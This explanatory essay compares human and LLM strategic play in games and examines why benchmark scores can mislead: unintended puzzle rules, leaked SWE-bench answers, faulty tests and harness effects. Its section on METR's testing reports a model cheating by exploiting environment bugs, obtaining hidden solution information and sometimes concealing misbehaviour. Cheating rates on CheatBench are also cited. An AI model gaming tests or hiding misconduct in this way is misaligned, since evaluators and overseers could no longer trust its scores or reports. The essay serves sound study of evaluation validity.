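Qian and colleagues interpret people's proposals as consistent with norms of fairness, which is plausible because some participants mentioned fairness when describing their strategies. But trading equal numbers of chips is also an easy rule to follow, and it doesn't generally divide the gains equally, as Ann and Ben's first trade illustrates. In the bargaining game with a shrinking sum of money, records of what players looked at helped distinguish fairness from limited calculation, and similar records could help here.

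GPT-4o's generosity also had a downside within its own group, where models often committed their chips early and then lacked the ones they needed for a better trade later. Both LLMs in the comparison date from 2024, so newer models may trade differently.

### Programs that predict rock-paper-scissors

Researchers who list candidate strategies in advance may leave out the one a player uses. *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026) tries to reduce this problem by having a computer search for the candidates. The team used records of 411 people who each played 300 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against one of 15 programmed opponents, and had four LLMs play the same opponents. Seven of the opponents followed a fixed rule 90% of the time, such as playing whatever would beat the other player's last move. The other eight looked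 for patterns in the other player's moves.

The search used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which an LLM repeatedly edits computer programs. It worked as follows:

1. Start with a program that gives rock, paper and scissors equal probabilities.
2. Have an LLM, here Gemini 2.5 Flash, propose changes to the code.
3. Fit the new program's numerical parameters to a player's recorded moves.
4. Score the program on how well it predicts moves that were not used for fitting, and on how simple its code is.
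5. Give some of the earlier programs and their scores to the LLM, and repeat.

For people and for each LLM, the researchers then selected the simplest program that predicted almost as well as the best one. The programs predicted moves better than an established type of model from behavioural game theory, and at least about as well as a flexible neural network.

Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did, mainly because they exploited the fixed-rule opponents sooner. People eventually reached similar win rates. The fourth LLM, the smaller GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the game went on.

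All the selected programs learned which moves had scored well and also tried to predict the opponent's next move, but they differed in how they predicted it. The programs for people and GPT OSS 120B counted how often the opponent had played each move. The Gemini programs kept a table of how often each move followed each other move, and GPT-5.1's program kept a larger table. If an opponent cycles through rock, paper and scissors, the simple counts are equal and don't help predict the next move, but a table of successive moves shows that paper always follows rock.

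The program for people can exploit the cycle without predicting the opponent's next move. It stores a value for each of its own moves after every combination of the two players' previous moves. The opponent always plays paper after rock, so the program can learn that scissors wins at that point. It therefore doesn't follow that people only count moves while the stronger LLMs track sequences. A person who thinks "paper comes next" might make the same moves as the program, so people may not separate values from predictions the way the program does.

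The prediction scores give a more direct reason for caution. *Strategic Thinking in LLMs vs. Humans*, a summary of the study, reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro's own program scored 0.507 at predicting Gemini 2.5 Pro's moves, where guessing scores 0.333. GPT-5.1's program scored 0.506 on the same moves, although it models the opponent differently, so the scores give almost no reason to prefer Gemini's own program. The program for people scored 0.476, which is some reason to reject it as a description of Gemini.

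The summary relies on the assumption that a program which predicts a player accurately works in a functionally similar way. Wang and colleagues do not claim this and describe their programs as hypotheses. They also note that the human program describes average behaviour, which may not match any individual. When they checked win rates, they gave the programs the real game history before each move. A stronger check would let the programs play whole games themselves, because Centaur also predicted well from real histories but diverged from people when it generated its own choices.

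The win rates provide evidence that doesn't depend on the programs. People and GPT OSS 120B did little better than chance against two of the more complex fixed-rule opponents, while the other three LLMs won more often. A player can't reliably beat such an opponent without using the pattern in its moves, so those three LLMs must have used information that people on average did not.

### Low guesses in number games

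In one number-guessing game, every player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. If the others pick at random, their average should be about 50, so a good guess is 33. If everyone reasons this way, a better guess is 22, and repeating the argument eventually leads to 0. Researchers often use these guesses to estimate how many steps of reasoning a player takes.

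A player who guesses 22 may have reasoned only two steps, or may be able to follow the argument all the way to 0 but expect the others to stop at 33. The player may also be repeating the number that won last time. The guess therefore depends on what the player expects from others as well as on how far the player can reason.

Dolan (2026), in *Scientists reveal the alien logic of AI*, reports on *Strategizing with AI*, a study by Alekseenko, Dagaev, Paklina and Parshakov. They gave versions of this game to five LLMs: Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Maverick, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o Mini. Each model answered 50 times in each version. In the two-thirds game, the models' average guesses ranged from 2.80 to 22.24, compared with an average of 36.73 for people in an earlier experiment.

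The lower guesses are closer to the theoretical solution but would often lose to people. If a large group's guesses average 36.73, the target is about 24.5, so a guess of 22 beats a guess of 3. *BehaviorBench* (2026) therefore tests models against recorded human guesses. In the study by Alekseenko and colleagues, models guessed lower when told to act as a person who scores well on a test of cognitive reflection, and higher when told to act as one who scores badly. Because the prompt can change a model's guess, the guess doesn't measure a fixed depth of reasoning.

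The two-player version can help distinguish players who understand the game from those who only guess low. If the guesses are *a* and *b*, their average is (*a* + *b*)/2 and the target is (*a* + *b*)/3. The target is below the midpoint between the guesses, so the lower guess always wins. Choosing 0 can therefore never lose, which makes it a dominant choice. With three players, 0 can lose. If the guesses are 0, 30 and 60, the target is 20 and the player who chose 30 wins.

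A player who understands how the two games differ should choose 0 against one opponent but may choose a higher number against two. Someone who just repeats "take two-thirds" would have no reason to treat the games differently. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), the same people played both games, so each person's choices can be compared.

Dolan reports that Alekseenko and colleagues found no case in which a model's written reasoning correctly explained the dominant choice. The models gave low numbers but reached them by estimating what the opponent would probably do. This is good evidence that the written arguments did not include the dominance shortcut, but weaker evidence about the computation behind the guesses, because a model's text can leave out what determined its answer. A guess above 0 would be clearer evidence, since a player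 who understood the two-player game would have no reason to make one.

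## High scores obtained without doing the intended task

A player can choose 0 in the two-player guessing game without understanding why 0 can't lose. Similarly, an agent can often get a high score on a test of ability without doing what the test's designers intended.

Suppose four pupils each score 20 out of 20 on a multiplication test with four options per question. Mia does the intended task and multiplies the numbers. Tom uses an unintended regularity in the options. He multiplies only the last digits, which is enough because the wrong options all end in other digits. For example, 37 × 43 must end in 1, and only one option does. Lena recalls leaked answers, which she memorised from last year's paper before the teacher reused it. Jonas exploits the scoring procedure by ticking all four boxes every time, because the marking machine awards a point whenever the right box has a tick.

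Changing the test can reveal differences between the pupils that their original scores don't show. The table shows the pupils' expected scores if Tom and Lena guess whenever their method fails.

| Pupil | Original test | New questions | All options end in the same digit | Teacher rejects multiple ticks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mia | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Tom | 20 | 20 | 5 | 20 |
| Lena | 20 | 5 | 20 | 20 |
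| Jonas | 20 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

Each change lowers only one pupil's score, which shows that this pupil wasn't multiplying. A teacher who only writes new questions would still believe that Tom and Jonas can multiply. Even Mia's perfect results don't prove that she multiplies, since some other method might also give the right answers after all three changes.

### Unintended rules in grid puzzles

AI models sometimes solve puzzles much as Tom does. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) tested three models on ConceptARC, a set of 480 coloured-grid puzzles like those in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle is built around a simple concept such as "inside and outside". They asked the models for both the output grid and the rule behind it. They compared the results with people's answers from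 an earlier study and classified each rule by hand as intended, unintended (it fits the examples but misses the concept) or incorrect (it doesn't fit the examples).

In one puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of a row. The models received digits in place of colours, and Claude Sonnet 4 got the right answer with a rule that sorts the least frequent digits and returns the second smallest. For a row of 2, 5, 8, both rules give 5, but for 5, 2, 8, the intended rule gives 2 and Claude's still gives 5. Someone who sees only the colours couldn't use Claude's rule, because the digits are arbitrary labels.

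The table shows results for models that could run Python code. The last three columns are shares of the correct outputs.

| Solver | Correct outputs | Intended rule | Unintended or incorrect rule | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 76% | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60% | 72% | 28% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| People | 73% | 74% | 7% | 19% |

People and o3 solved about the same number of puzzles, but o3's correct outputs came with an unintended or incorrect rule almost four times as often. The size of this gap is uncertain because 19% of people's rules were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of those were unintended or incorrect, the human share would be 26%, about the same as o3's. If we leave them out, it is 9%.

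People also saw images, while the models in this table saw digits. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that people might use some of the same shortcuts if they saw digits. Their main point doesn't depend on the human comparison. The models' own rules often suggest that the models aren't reasoning with humanlike abstractions, although others had taken high scores on this type of puzzle as evidence that they were.

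The stated rules matched the output grids in over 90% of cases, but, as with other written reasoning, that doesn't show that the model used them. When the researchers ran a subset of puzzles three times without Python, a model's rule got the same classification all three times in only about 55% of cases. The percentages therefore describe a model's tendencies over many puzzles, not a fixed method for each one.

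Scores can also be too low. When o3 received the puzzles as images instead of digits, it stated the intended rule for 40% of them but produced the correct grid for only 29%.

Beger and colleagues tested how much models depend on the digits in ARC puzzles by replacing them with symbols such as & and @ in two public puzzle sets. GPT-5.2's average accuracy over two runs fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. The symbols don't change the puzzles themselves, so part of the original score depended on the digits.

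The researchers attribute the drop to training on ARC puzzles in the usual format. It could come from shortcuts based on the order of the digits, memories of particular puzzles, or more difficulty reading grids of symbols. Shuffling which digit stands for which colour would help to separate these explanations, because it keeps the familiar format but disrupts any rule based on the digits' order.

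### New puzzles

ConceptARC has been public since 2023, so recent models may have seen its puzzles in training. For *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) therefore wrote a program that generates new puzzles for the same concepts. They used it to make 1,600 puzzles with ten test grids each, and checked them all by hand. Using many test grids makes an unintended rule less likely to succeed by luck.

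The best of the open-weight models, which anyone can download, solved 63% of the test grids. But every model solved all ten grids for less than 24% of the puzzles. If a model either applied a puzzle's rule correctly to all ten grids or solved none of them, its two percentages would be equal.

Such partial success could come from an unintended rule or from mistakes in applying the right one. A model that always infers the right rule but makes a mistake on 10% of grids would solve all ten grids in only 35% of puzzles (0.9¹⁰). Telling the two explanations apart would require examining the failed grids.

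Researchers who use new items to detect leaked answers must also make sure they are as hard as the old ones. A model that scores 80% on old puzzles and 60% on new ones may have memorised some of the old ones, or the new ones may be harder. Testing people who have seen neither set would help distinguish these explanations.

### Leaked answers and faulty tests

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems taken from bugs that people reported and fixed in 12 public software projects. A model reads the bug report and the unfixed code, then writes a fix without seeing the tests that will check it. Companies widely used the scores to compare models until February 2026, when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers stop reporting them.

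Because the projects are public, their code and fixes can end up in training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models (GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash) about each problem for up to 15 turns. A separate model judged how much specific information each answer revealed, and another checked the strongest cases to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much itself. All three models could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some problems. OpenAI compares this exposure to showing students the questions and answers before an exam.

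The audit also found faulty tests. OpenAI had experienced engineers review 138 problems that o3 didn't consistently solve in 64 attempts, and at least 59.4% had serious flaws. Some tests rejected correct fixes for lacking a specific implementation detail, such as a function name that the problem description never mentioned. Others checked for features that the description didn't ask for.

That is about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full set. A model that solved every problem except these would score about 84%. The best reported score was already 80.9%, so models could improve only a little more without solving problems that OpenAI considered extremely difficult or impossible.

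The flawed problems can also help detect leaked answers, because a solver who hasn't seen the original fix should usually fail them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One required a parameter that wasn't explicitly requested in the report, and GPT-5.2 recalled in its written reasoning roughly which software version had introduced it.

A model that can recite a fix has almost certainly seen it, but it might have solved the problem anyway. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve problems they had seen, but didn't estimate how many points this added to their scores. Leaked answers raise scores and faulty tests lower them, so a score of 80% could overstate or understate a model's programming ability. The research organisation Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

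Teaching to the test can have a similar effect in schools, even if nobody leaks a question. In 1991, Daniel Koretz and colleagues described a school district that had switched to a different standardised test. Average scores in third-grade mathematics fell by about half a school year, then recovered over the next few years. When the researchers gave the old test again, pupils scored about half a school year lower than pupils had before the switch. Teachers had probably adapted their lessons to the new test, so the recovery didn't show that pupils had become better at mathematics in general.

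### GPT-5.6 Sol and the time horizon

Exploiting the scoring procedure can make a score almost impossible to interpret. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had this problem in June when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks.

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, in the time a human expert would need, at which an agent should succeed half of the time. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR runs a model about eight times on each task and fits a logistic curve to the results. One way to write the curve is

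*P*(success) = 1/(1 + (*t*/*H*)^*k*),

where *t* is the human time, *H* is the horizon and *k* is how steeply success declines. If *H* is 4 hours and *k* is 1, the model should complete 80% of one-hour tasks, 50% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 16-hour tasks.

GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated, which METR defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task disallows. In some runs, it obtained information about the solution that the task was supposed to hide. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested on the same software. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted these runs.

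| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ because they count cheating differently. Suppose a model completes a task properly in two of eight runs, cheats in five and fails in one. Its success rate is 25% (2/8) if cheating counts as failure, 67% (2/3) if METR discards the cheating runs, and 88% (7/8) if cheating counts as success.

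METR normally counts cheating as failure. This makes sense for measuring how often the model will do the work as instructed, but it may underestimate what the model could do, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task properly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the runs with cheating instead assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in the other runs. If it cheats mainly when a task is too hard, the remaining runs make it look too capable.

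METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. Besides the disagreement over cheating, the task set contains few long tasks. In January, METR (2026) reported that only 31 of the 228 tasks would take people eight hours or more. It had measured human times for five of those and estimated the rest. Discarding the cheating runs left several informative long tasks with no data, which helps explain why the upper limit of the resulting estimate is 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work. The 270-hour figure is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

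The shape of the curve adds further uncertainty because it depends on the assumption that tasks get steadily harder for AI models as the logarithm of human time increases. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that difficulty hardly increases between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and tasks that take 30. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

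METR concluded from other benchmark scores and the long-term trend that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly better than the best existing models at software and research tasks. OpenAI supplied some of those scores and had to approve the post before publication. METR says this review did not change its conclusions.

In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Longer tasks should make long horizons easier to measure, but evaluators still have to decide how to count cheating.

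### Transcript review and disputed runs

Evaluators need to read transcripts, the records of what the model wrote and did, to decide which runs involved cheating, and this review is never complete. Suppose a model solves 30 of 100 tasks properly, cheats on 40 and fails 30. If reviewers catch 80% of the cheating, the eight cheating runs they miss count as successes, and the apparent success rate is 38% instead of 30%. So even the strictest treatment in METR's table could overestimate what the model can do.

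METR noted that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes concealed misbehaviour, and warned that a later model that appeared to misbehave much less might only have learned to avoid detection.

How often models cheat also depends on their instructions. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reports that cheating rates on CheatBench, a test by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. Mantas Mazeika, a CheatBench researcher, said that instructions such as "Do your own work" can sometimes reduce cheating. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and tasks affects how often a model cheats. Researchers should therefore compare models' cheating rates under the same instructions.

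If people disagree about whether a run was legitimate, evaluators can report it separately. For the task with eight runs, they would report two proper successes, five disputed runs and one failure. Readers could then calculate all three success rates, or reclassify a run if they disagree with the reviewers. A single success rate of 25% would not show that the model failed outright only once.

### One model with two scores

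The software around a model, which researchers call a harness, can change its score as much as cheating can. The harness gives the model information, carries out its actions and determines what the model can remember from earlier steps.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows how much a score can depend on the harness. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so players must work out the rules and goals by playing. The score compares the number of actions a player uses with a human baseline. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% on one harness and 99.9% on another.

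With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it saves. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories. The table shows Astra's scores at four reasoning effort settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
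| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The two best scores come from different settings, but the harness makes a large difference at every effort level. Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter and no reasoning effort than with the Standard harness and maximum effort. A person would face a similar handicap if they forgot their reasoning after every move and had to continue from their notes.

Neither score involves cheating, and both are useful. The Standard harness tests models from different companies under the same conditions, while the Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize now reports both scores and labels them separately.

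Comparing scores from different harnesses is misleading. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still much higher than Sol's score, so the harness doesn't explain the whole gap between the models.

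Sol's score also depended on the harness. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score rose from 13.3% to 38.3% on a public set of games when OpenAI preserved Sol's reasoning and condensed its history. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would have scored 48% on the same games.

### Legitimate but unusual methods

While playing, Astra developed a compact notation for the positions of objects, the rules it had inferred and its planned moves. Another harness allowed it to run code, and there it wrote small programs for individual games, including one that found routes through a maze. Few people would play this way. ARC Prize treats the results with code as the combined performance of the model and its tools, and notes that its human testers had no such tools.

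Beger and colleagues similarly don't regard unintended rules as incorrect, and they point out that unusual reasoning can be valuable, for instance in finding new patterns in scientific data. An unusual method undermines a score only if it breaks the rules of the task or would fail in the situations where the score is supposed to predict performance.

Tom's method is mathematically sound, and the test doesn't forbid it. It becomes a problem if the teacher concludes that he can work out a bill, because a bill doesn't come with options to choose from. A pupil who calculates 19 × 21 as 20² − 1 is also using a shortcut, but hers doesn't depend on having options, so she will get the bill right.

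The same action can be legitimate in one setting and cheating in another. A programmer who remembers an existing fix for a fault should use it at work. But in a test of whether the programmer can repair unfamiliar code, remembering the fix makes the result for that problem worthless.
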